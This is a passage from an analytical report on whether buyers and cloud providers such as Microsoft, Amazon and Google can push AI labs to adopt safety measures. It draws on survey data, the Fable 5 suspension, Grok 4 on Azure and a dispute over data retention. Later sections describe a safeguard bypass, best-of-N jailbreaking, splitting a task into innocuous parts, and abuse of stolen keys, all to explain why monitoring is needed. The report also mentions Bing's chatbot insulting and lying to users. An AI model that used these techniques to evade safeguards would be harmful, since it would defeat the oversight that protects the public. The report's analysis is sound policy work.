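The lower figure fits the quarter's revenue better. A run rate of $50 billion at the end of September implies revenue of about $4.2 billion that month and $5.8 billion in July and August combined. A run rate of $70 billion implies $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in the previous two months combined. Monthly revenue would then have averaged less in July and August than in the second quarter, before nearly tripling in September. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has also said publicly that the company ended the quarter close to $50 billion. Still, the two reports may use different definitions. OpenAI's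 measure combines active subscriptions with annualized recent usage, and a figure that included Microsoft's share of sales would be higher.

The rise in the third quarter does not prove that buyers ignored the break-in. OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, and the Journal reports that sales surged afterwards, but sales might have grown faster without the break-in. Many customers also had subscriptions or contracts they could not end immediately, so a company that decided to leave in August might have kept paying for months.

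The Journal's sources blame the autumn slowdown largely on the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2, although that delay could make the slowdown look like a late reaction to the break-in. If they are right, buyers responded strongly to the quality of OpenAI's models, and any response to safety was too small to detect by comparison. But the sources may not know every customer's reasons. An incident can also reduce sales without any customer objecting to it, if the lab delays its next product to fix the problem.

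Total revenue can also hide what individual large buyers did. Losing a customer that spends $500 million a year would reduce revenue by $125 million a quarter, which would be hard to notice when quarterly revenue rose by $3.3 billion. A buyer that stayed with OpenAI but demanded stricter controls might not affect revenue at all.

OpenAI could get a clearer answer from its own records by comparing customers whose contracts came up for renewal just before the break-in became public with those whose contracts came up just after. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so a lower renewal rate in the second would suggest that the news led some customers to leave. Outsiders could look for a sudden fall in use of OpenAI's models on OpenRouter, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month, and some customers may have left OpenAI to try it.

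## What surveys and sudden losses of access show about readiness to switch

Payment records show which labs businesses use, but not how they would cope without one. Several companies have surveyed managers about this, and in June 2026 a government order left everyone using Anthropic's two newest models looking for a replacement overnight.

### What managers expect

Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications, asked 542 American executives and other decision-makers what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended tomorrow. All of them worked at organisations that pay for AI. The survey ran from 30 January to 6 February 2026, and *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports the results.

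Only 6% could stop using the vendor without interruption, and another 20% would lose efficiency but keep their core functions. For 47%, at least one key business function would stop working correctly. The remaining 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. ITPro later described the 47% as enterprises that would stop functioning properly, which is a much stronger claim, since a retailer that loses a key function such as its customer-service chatbot can still sell its products.

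Of these managers, 89% thought they could change vendor within four weeks, and 13% thought they could do it in a day. But two thirds had already tried to migrate between AI platforms, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken significantly more effort than expected. That group is 38% of the whole sample, and at most 11% of the sample expected a move to take longer than four weeks, so at least 27% had been through a difficult or failed migration and still thought they could complete one within four weeks. Some may have learned from the first attempt. Zapier counts failed migrations together with those that were harder than expected, so others may have finished within a month despite the difficulty.

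Zapier benefits if managers worry about lock-in, since it advertises its software as a way to change models without rebuilding everything around them. "AI vendor" can also mean companies other than the labs. Some respondents may have been thinking of a company that sells an AI sales assistant, and that company could perhaps switch to another lab's model without its customers noticing.

Asking buyers how they would cope with losing access tomorrow also makes them look weaker than they would be in a negotiation. A buyer that threatens to leave can choose the date and spend six months testing a replacement first. Its ability to cope with a sudden loss of access matters mainly if the lab might cut it off.

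### Several labs, but one for each job

In Zapier's survey, 44% of companies used several AI vendors at once to spread their risk. Other surveys give higher figures. Dataiku, which sells a platform for managing models from different labs, commissioned a survey of 600 chief information officers (CIOs). Of these, 81% expected to rely on at least two language model providers in 2026 to stay competitive. The Harris Poll ran the survey online from 11 December 2025 to 7 January 2026, according to Dataiku's full report.

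The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The firm drew its sample from a database of executives whose companies were already using AI, and warns that it may over-represent advanced users.

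Many companies use several labs, yet many would still lose a key function without their main vendor, most likely because they use each lab for different tasks. An earlier Andreessen Horowitz survey covered 100 CIOs in May 2025. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that companies buy from several labs mainly because each lab's models are better at different tasks, and less to avoid lock-in. One customer preferred Claude for writing and OpenAI's models for answering complex questions.

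Suppose an insurer uses Claude to write software, GPT to answer customers and Gemini to summarise claims. In a survey, it would report using three labs, but if it lost access to Claude, its programmers would have no model that day. A second insurer uses only two labs but has tested both on every task and can send any request to either. It would look less diversified, but it could lose either lab and still do every task if the other had enough capacity.

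The first insurer still has some advantage over a company with a single supplier. It has already signed contracts with OpenAI and Google and approved their security, which is part of the work of switching. It would still have to adapt its prompts and tools and test them on the new task. Azure's usage records only partly support this, since most firms with several models there gave the secondary ones less than a tenth of their work.

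### Agents and the cost of leaving

Agents may be making it harder for companies to switch models. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that in 2024 most companies were designing their software so that they could easily replace one model with another. By 2025, companies that had built agents were more reluctant to switch, because changing one step could disrupt later steps. One executive, whose company had tuned all its prompts for OpenAI, complained that "changing models is now a task that can take a lot of engineering time."

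The 2026 survey also reports rising switching costs. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that many OpenAI customers kept using older models that still worked well enough. They do not say how long switching now takes or how much it costs, so the size of the increase is unclear.

At the end of 2025, only 16% of large companies' AI deployments and 27% of start-ups' counted as true agents in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Most of the rest followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single call to a model. These should be easier to move to another model than agents are, although companies have probably built many more agents since.

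### How many buyers have changed labs

*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) found that few buyers change provider. From 30 June to 10 July 2025, the venture capital firm surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies building AI products. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, 23% had not changed models and 11% had changed provider. Menlo Ventures concludes that switching is fairly easy but increasingly rare.

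The other surveys appear to show much more movement.

| Survey | Period covered | What respondents had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Past year | Changed provider | 11% |
| Dataiku and Harris, winter 2025–26 | Ever | Switched language models | 55% |
| Zapier (Flanigan), early 2026 | Ever | Tried to migrate between AI platforms | 66% |

The surveys contradict each other less than their percentages suggest, because they count different things. A company that left OpenAI in 2023 would count in the last two rows but not in the first, and Zapier also counts failed attempts. Dataiku presents its 55% as evidence of moves between providers, but a CIO who had replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o could truthfully claim to have switched language models. In Menlo's survey, 77% had changed models in some way, but only 11% had changed provider. The 11% is the most relevant figure for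 a buyer's leverage over a lab, since only those moves took business away from a lab.

Menlo may be biased because it invests in Anthropic, which led its ranking of labs and would benefit if customers rarely leave their provider. Menlo's sample is also small, so 11% of its 150 respondents is only about 16 or 17 people.

The two venture capital firms disagree about which lab leads, and each puts a lab it has invested in first. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, combined a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers with public financial figures. They estimate that Anthropic received 40% of large companies' spending on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Two months later, Wang, Kahl and Xu at Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on language models at about 56%.

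Bias is one possible reason the two surveys differ. Another is that Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding start-ups, many of which spend heavily on Claude. Whatever the reason, neither survey is a safe basis for estimating how much business a lab would lose if a particular kind of customer left.

Menlo's figures also show how a lab can lose market share even if few customers leave. Tully and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. Menlo Ventures reports that annual spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over about six months of that period, so OpenAI's sales could still have grown, as the leading labs' traffic on OpenRouter did.

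Menlo Ventures reports that performance drives buyers' choices, while Dataiku found that the main reason for switching was cost. These may be different buyers, since engineers building a product tend to want the best model and CIOs have to pay for it. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that security had become a more important criterion, but a company can care about the security of its own data without considering how a lab tests its next model. Zapier's respondents mentioned migration problems, falling service quality and sudden price rises. None of the worries Flanigan lists concerns a model's danger to outsiders, though respondents would be unlikely to raise that when asked about lock-in. In the same survey, 29% sought shorter or more flexible contracts to keep their freedom to leave.

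### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and had used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

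Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

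Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recorded when he lost access to Fable by running a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute. The script failed at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order, and returned an error message with the instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The next day, he gave Opus a database programming problem, and it found several promising solutions.

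A company might have had more work to do to switch to Opus. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised Anthropic's customers to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models, including through routing rules and fallbacks. They also needed to check whether promises to their own customers, testing procedures or industry regulations required a review before the switch.

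Mythos came back first, on 26 June, when the government allowed Anthropic to restore it for some American organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own apps and API the next day. It had been unavailable for almost three weeks, after about three days on sale. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, with no fixed date, only a promise to restore it as quickly as possible.

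How customers coped is much harder to establish. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had prepared to lose a model barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble, but he gave no numbers. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable went back to GPT-5.5 or older Opus models, a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Neither account measures how much work moved to another lab.

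Anthropic's revenue shows no obvious damage. The company earned more in the third quarter, which began the day Fable returned, than in the first half of the year. But growth that fast could hide the loss of many customers, and Fable's return may have brought in new business.

Daily traffic on OpenRouter would be a better guide. A researcher could compare the fall in Fable's use with any unusual rise in the use of Opus 4.8 and of other labs' models. The suspension began on a Friday night, so the comparison would have to allow for the usual drop in weekend traffic. It would also have to end before 16 June, when a Chinese lab released GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable coding model.

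Even a precise measurement would be weak evidence of how buyers would cope without Anthropic. Few companies could have built much around Fable in only three days. They could also move to Opus without signing a new contract or approving a new supplier, and those who did remained Anthropic customers. If Anthropic had switched off every Claude model, customers would have had the harder task of adapting their prompts and agents to another lab's models. Mythos users may have had more difficulty, since Anthropic claims that no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

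Having an account at a second lab would not have fully protected a company either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company with accounts at both labs could still use GPT-5.5, but it might have been unable to get either lab's newest model. Multi-homing works best when the labs' problems are unrelated, but the same government can restrict several labs at once.

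The government obtained a change that affected everyone who used Fable, and no customer had to threaten to leave. The order left Anthropic unable to sell Fable to anyone, which in the earlier formula is like losing every Fable customer with a replacement rate of zero. Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious, but it trained a new safety classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique over 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests.

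### When the lab leaves first

A lab can also cut off a buyer by choice. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude 3 models to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned Anthropic's shortage of computing capacity.

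Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other suppliers, offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts. It could therefore keep operating, but its efforts to keep Claude available suggest that it could not replace Claude completely. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Cognition, another start-up, bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored access. Any loss of Windsurf customers that summer would therefore be hard to attribute to the missing models alone.

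Anthropic probably risked less revenue by cutting Windsurf's access to Claude than the size of the account suggests. Windsurf users who connected their own Anthropic accounts became direct customers, and others could use Claude in a rival coding tool. If Anthropic was short of computing capacity, it would also have been able to replace more of the lost revenue by selling the freed capacity to other customers.

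The coding tool Cursor got much more warning. SpaceX, which also owns the lab xAI, had bought Cursor, and on 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models, proposing 12 November as the date. That gave Cursor almost 11 weeks, whereas more than half of the managers in Zapier's survey thought they could change vendor within five working days. Cursor was also unusually well prepared. It had long offered models from several labs, a range that Tully and colleagues credit with helping it win customers from GitHub Copilot, and it had built a model of its own from an open Chinese one.

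Cursor users who prefer GPT can pick another model and stay with Cursor, or leave for Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI loses revenue only from those who stay, so it may have given up much less than Cursor was paying it.

In both cases, the lab was reacting to a competitor buying, or planning to buy, its customer, and it did not cite safety as the reason. But a lab could also cut off access in response to a safety condition it didn't want. A buyer that depends on one lab should have a replacement tested and approved before it threatens to switch, because the lab might end the contract first.

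## Case evidence from cloud partners: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are much harder for a lab to cut off than Windsurf or Cursor. Amazon resells Claude, uses it in its own products, owns part of Anthropic, rents it chips and data centres, and competes with it by making the Nova models. Google and Microsoft have the same five roles. Each role gives a cloud company a different threat it can make against a lab and a different reason not to carry it out.

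| Role | What the cloud company could threaten | What carrying out the threat might cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Removing the lab's models from its catalogue | Fees, and customers who move to another cloud |
| Customer | Using another model in its own products | The work of switching and any loss of quality |
| Investor | Refusing to invest more | A fall in the value of the shares it already owns |
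| Supplier | Refusing to provide more chips | Sales of computing power |
| Rival | Promoting its own models over the lab's | Sales to customers who prefer the lab's models |

Leverage here means the ability to threaten to withhold purchases, which only resellers and customers have. But a lab could worry more about a threat to its chip supply than about losing any customer, so a cloud partner's roles are hard to separate in practice.

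### Why computing commitments bind both sides

According to Alba and colleagues, Anthropic's prospectus lists minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these sums even if it doesn't use the capacity. Spread evenly from mid-2026, the commitments come to about $15 billion a year for Google and $10.5 billion for Amazon. The three clouds together would have earned $1.2 billion to $2.7 billion from reselling Claude in the first half of 2026, assuming fees of 16 to 35 cents per dollar of sales. A cloud company therefore takes in much more by selling computing power to Anthropic than by selling Claude to others, though computing power also costs more to provide.

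The commitments make it hard for Anthropic to leave a cloud provider. If Amazon demanded a safety condition and Anthropic moved its work to Google in protest, Anthropic would still owe Amazon the money it had committed. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that moving would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient.

Amazon would also find it hard to drop Claude. It can collect the $110 billion only if Anthropic remains able to pay, and dropping Claude would cut Anthropic's revenue, almost half of which comes through the cloud marketplaces. It would also damage Amazon's investment. Alba and colleagues put Amazon's economic stake at roughly 9%, which would be worth $180 billion at the $2 trillion valuation that Reuters says Anthropic is seeking. If dropping Claude lowered that valuation by 1%, Amazon's stake would lose $1.8 billion in value.

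A cloud company would lose less from a lab's collapse if it could resell the capacity. In an internal document obtained by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, one cloud company argued that if its partner lab defaulted, which it considered improbable, it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself. But the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) relies on documents from 2024 or earlier, when Anthropic's publicly reported commitments to Amazon and Google were only a few billion dollars each. Reselling $110 billion of capacity would be harder, especially if the lab had failed because demand for AI had collapsed.

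Cloud companies have more room to apply pressure before they sign a contract. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for extra capacity on Tensor Processing Units, Google's AI chips, between 2028 and 2031. Google could set conditions before agreeing to supply its part. According to Reuters, Anthropic warns in its filing that depending on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and "adversely affect our access to compute". Anthropic adds that the cloud companies' knowledge of its prices could influence how they allocate computing power and how hard they try to sell Claude. These warnings are about commercial rivalry, but a cloud company could use the same means to press for a safety condition.

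Anthropic has other suppliers. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, and Zvi quotes a report that it will spend up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Zvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the minimums owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft are about a third of that.

Cloud providers also have financial reasons not to slow a lab down. If Amazon insisted on a delay that cost Anthropic $2 billion, Amazon would bear about $180 million of that through its stake. It might also sell less computing power, since a lab that trains fewer models needs fewer chips beyond its minimum commitment. Google has promised to invest another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. If those are sales targets, a long delay could put that investment at risk.

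As a competitor, however, Google could gain from a delay to Claude, because some customers would buy Gemini instead. This would make it hard for Google to ask for a delay, since Anthropic would have good reason to suspect its motives even if the safety concern were real.

### What rights the clouds have obtained

The FTC report is the best public source on what cloud companies ask for in private negotiations. In January 2024, the agency ordered the companies in three partnerships (Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic) to provide information, and its staff published their findings a year later.

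At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's leaders to consult with or advise the lab. One gave the cloud company input on a subject that the FTC redacted from its report, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board, but gave up the seat in 2024. The FTC notes that the companies used these rights to different degrees.

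The cloud companies obtained much more specific rights over sales. At least one contract effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model through its own API before its partner's cloud offered it. One cloud company said it had sought equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff, among other things. It called getting new models at the same time as everyone else its "core ask".

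A rule like this could affect safety even though its terms don't cover it. Suppose a lab is unsure about a new model and wants to offer it only through its own API for a month, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model quickly. If the contract requires a simultaneous launch in the cloud, the lab must either release the model more widely than it wanted or not release it at all, so the rule could lead to either less caution or more caution.

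Safety comes up only once in the FTC's account of these control rights. When Microsoft gave up its board seat, a company spokesperson said there would be regular meetings to ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". These meetings would let Microsoft raise concerns but would not entitle it to delay a model.

The clouds may still have had safety rights, since the FTC was studying competition and the blacked-out subject could have been safety. The report does show that cloud companies could negotiate detailed terms when they wanted something. They also had information that was useful in negotiations. At least one could see how many customers used its partner's own API, and one received weekly data on revenue trends, which would help it judge how much the lab needed its marketplace.

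### The safety board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

Microsoft came closer than Amazon or Google to having a formal say in how a lab releases its models. It first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft's (2023) response to the UK AI Safety Summit describes a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the two companies established in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft says they reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

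If the board could stop a first release, it had power over the whole lab, because no customer could use a model the board was holding back. But Microsoft doesn't describe the board as a condition it imposed on OpenAI. The companies set the thresholds together, and OpenAI may have wanted the reviews as much as Microsoft did.

Microsoft was the less cautious party in the best-known dispute over the board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation that found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a directors' meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely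 ignored". Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the tests but later confirmed it.

OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing's chatbot. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023. Within days it insulted some users and lied to others, and Microsoft then limited its responses. That month, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended public testing by saying "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

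OpenAI could do little to enforce the board's rules because it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. It could also lose control of who used its models. The Pentagon reportedly experimented with OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023, when OpenAI's policy prohibited military use, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models Despite Ban*. Microsoft confirmed that its service had become available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's terms. A government buyer could therefore avoid a lab's restriction by buying its models from another seller.

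### How Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties

Microsoft and OpenAI have since revised their partnership twice, and Microsoft has found other sources of models. Microsoft sets out the first revision in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025) and the second in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

| Change | OpenAI's outside option | Microsoft's outside option |
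|---|---|---|
| From 2019: Microsoft is OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | Poor, since it can't turn to another cloud | Fairly good by 2023, since it has rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025: OpenAI can buy computing power elsewhere without offering Microsoft the business first; Microsoft can pursue AGI without OpenAI | Better for computing, but its API stays exclusive to Azure | Better, since it can develop competing models |
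| November 2025: Microsoft signs a cloud deal with Anthropic | Slightly worse, since Azure customers can choose Claude | Better, since it has a second leading lab's models to sell |
| April 2026: OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud | Much better | Worse as a reseller, since customers can get the same models elsewhere |
| June 2026: Microsoft has its own frontier models | Slightly worse | Better, if the models are good enough |

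Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology are especially valuable in a dispute. In 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", a remark quoted in the FTC report. Microsoft now has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, so OpenAI could not easily cut Microsoft off as it proposed to do with Cursor.

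The only explicit reference to safety in either announcement is in the October 2025 agreement, which extends Microsoft's licence to models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft does not explain the phrase. Because it qualifies Microsoft's licence, it may restrict how Microsoft uses the models rather than how OpenAI trains or releases them. Neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board.

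The same agreement committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, which limited its new freedom to use other clouds. Anthropic has a similar obligation to pay Amazon. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, so it too would lose money if OpenAI delayed a profitable model.

The second revision followed a dispute. In February 2026, OpenAI made a $50 billion deal with Amazon. The next month, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action, according to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, complained in a leaked memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds before Microsoft officially permitted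 them.

Microsoft seems to have traded its exclusivity for money. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of OpenAI's models, and it kept its own share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not OpenAI achieves AGI. New OpenAI products still appear on Azure first in most circumstances. Microsoft announced no new safety condition, although the contract is private.

The new terms probably also weakened Microsoft's leverage as a reseller. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft used to pass on 20% of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models through Azure. If Microsoft now pays OpenAI nothing for these sales, even under a private agreement, OpenAI would lose no direct income if its models were removed from Azure. It would gain if some of those customers then bought from it directly, even after paying Microsoft its share. OpenAI might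 still want to be on Azure to reach new customers and keep them away from Anthropic. But a threat to drop OpenAI's models would be much weaker than a similar threat to Anthropic, which keeps most of what customers spend on Claude through the clouds.

Microsoft has been reducing its dependence on OpenAI by developing models in-house (Sweezy, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, 2026). Two months after Sweezy's report, an analysis of Microsoft's filings suggested that around 70% of its AI revenue still depended on OpenAI (Corden, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, 2026). If that is right, Microsoft could in principle have replaced OpenAI in several ways, but would have lost a great deal by doing so suddenly.

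### Grok 4 on Azure

The clearest case of a cloud company holding back a model on safety grounds involves xAI's Grok 4. Microsoft began offering Grok 3 on Azure in May 2025, with a free preview for customers (Microsoft, 2025). It was preparing to add Grok 4 when Grok produced material sympathetic to Nazism, which alarmed people inside Microsoft, according to Tom Warren's *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (The Verge, 2025).

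Microsoft spent July attacking Grok 4 to find its weaknesses (red teaming). One of Warren's sources described some of the early results as "very ugly". Microsoft usually adds OpenAI's new models to Azure as soon as they come out, but in August it was planning to offer Grok 4 to only a handful of customers in a private preview.

Microsoft made the model generally available later that year. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* reports that the two companies had worked together for a month to "enhance responsible design" and that Grok 4 had gone through safety tests and compliance checks. Microsoft also turned on its own content filter by default and included it in the price. It warned customers that Grok 4 was not a "deploy and forget model" and said work to make it safer would continue.

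The announcement doesn't say what Microsoft demanded or what xAI changed. The filter is an account-level safeguard that screens what Azure customers send and receive, so it would not have benefited someone using Grok 4 directly through xAI. The joint work might have improved the model for everyone, but Microsoft could also have meant better filtering, documentation or instructions on Azure alone.

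It is also unclear whether xAI gave way to a threat. Microsoft may have delayed the launch until its own staff were satisfied, and xAI may have been glad to help. It would help to test whether the version of Grok 4 that xAI sold directly answered the same dangerous requests equally often before and after that month. If it did, the changes probably applied only to Azure.

Microsoft lost little by delaying Grok. Most Azure customers could use OpenAI's models while they waited, and Microsoft's own reputation could have suffered if Grok had insulted its customers' users. Microsoft would have lost much more by holding back GPT-4 or Claude. The case shows that a cloud company can delay its own sales of a model that few of its customers depend on, but not that it can make a lab delay the model everywhere.

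Other examples are hard to find. Microsoft's limit on its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 was about data retention. Amazon's researchers found the weakness that led Anthropic to strengthen Fable's safeguards, but the pressure came from the US government's export controls. There is no sign that Amazon threatened to stop selling or using Claude.

### Whether the clouds could demand more

One explanation for the lack of cases is that the clouds could impose safety conditions but choose not to. They have obtained detailed terms on release dates and revenue, so they know how to bargain with labs. Microsoft's bargaining position was strongest when OpenAI could sell its API only through Azure, and according to the public record, Microsoft took risks during that period that OpenAI advised against. When Microsoft gave up that exclusivity, the terms it announced were about money and access.

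The other explanation is that a cloud company cannot impose much on a model's developer, because customers would buy the same model through another cloud. This weakens the company's threat to drop the model. In an example with partly invented numbers, a cloud company sells $8 billion of Claude a year and keeps a 16% fee. If it drops Claude, two thirds of that business moves to another cloud, and the rest stays and switches to a different model, on which the company earns the same fee.

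The cloud company would lose its fee on the $5.3 billion of sales that moved, or about $850 million. Anthropic would lose only the $2.7 billion of sales that stayed behind. Those sales earned it about $900 million after the fee and serving costs, which were 50% of sales. If Anthropic could replace 80% of them, its loss would shrink to $180 million, and in that case the cloud company would lose almost five times as much. The cloud company might lose more, since customers who move to another cloud for Claude may take their data storage and other work with them.

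Exclusivity would reverse the result. If customers could buy Claude only through this one cloud company, and all of them stayed and chose another model, the cloud company would lose no fees. Anthropic would lose $8 billion of sales, which are worth about $2.7 billion to it. If it replaced 80% of those sales, its loss would fall to roughly $540 million. Avoiding that loss could justify accepting an expensive account-level condition, but not a lab-wide condition costing $2 billion. The threat would be large enough to win the lab-wide condition only if Anthropic could replace less than about a quarter of the business.

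Both explanations probably hold, for different conditions and at different times. Microsoft could have used its position more before April 2026, though even then OpenAI earned much of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, which people could buy outside Azure's catalogue. Today, Claude is available on all three major clouds and OpenAI can sell on any of them, so no single reseller can keep either lab's models from customers who want them. A cloud company can still insist on its own filters and tests, as Microsoft did with Grok 4, so if it doesn't do this for another model, it more likely chose not to than lacked the power.

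If all three clouds refused to sell a model until the lab met the same condition, customers could no longer avoid the refusal by changing clouds. They could still buy directly from the lab; Anthropic's marketplace customers, for example, already have contracts with it. The lab would also keep its existing computing contracts unless the clouds broke them. A joint refusal would carry a legal risk because the three companies compete with one another and with the labs. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ties to the clouds have already attracted antitrust scrutiny. An agreement among the clouds to keep a rival's model off the market would probably attract more, even if they all believed the model was dangerous.

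## Case evidence from the dispute over data retention for safety monitoring

In 2026, large buyers got Anthropic to change one of its safety measures without organising a boycott. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began keeping customers' prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days to look for misuse. Under the rule, set out in Anthropic's help page *Covered Models*, zero data retention was unavailable on every platform that offered the two models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

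Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected companies that had zero data retention, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and health care. They could keep using older Claude models on their existing terms. To use Fable, those that bought directly from Anthropic had to turn on retention for at least one workspace (a separate area within their account), and those on Azure had to create a separate subscription.

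According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff could not normally read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* reports that Anthropic deleted most data after 30 days but could keep flagged content for up to two years.

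Amazon's customers got conflicting accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic said that data from Bedrock stayed within AWS. But AWS warned in its launch announcement, quoted by TomAnthony in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, that the data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary".

### Why detection needs stored data

A lab can check for misuse without storing requests by using an automated classifier that examines each one as it arrives and can block it. But once a request is deleted, the lab cannot compare it with later ones.

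One attack that exploits this is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each version may look like a borderline question on its own, but seeing all 200 together would leave little doubt about what the sender was doing.

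Attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. A network engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

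Stolen passwords and access keys are a third problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that each request made with a stolen key looks ordinary on its own. The requests stand out only against the account's usual behaviour, such as when an insurer's account that normally summarises claims starts searching for software flaws at three in the morning.

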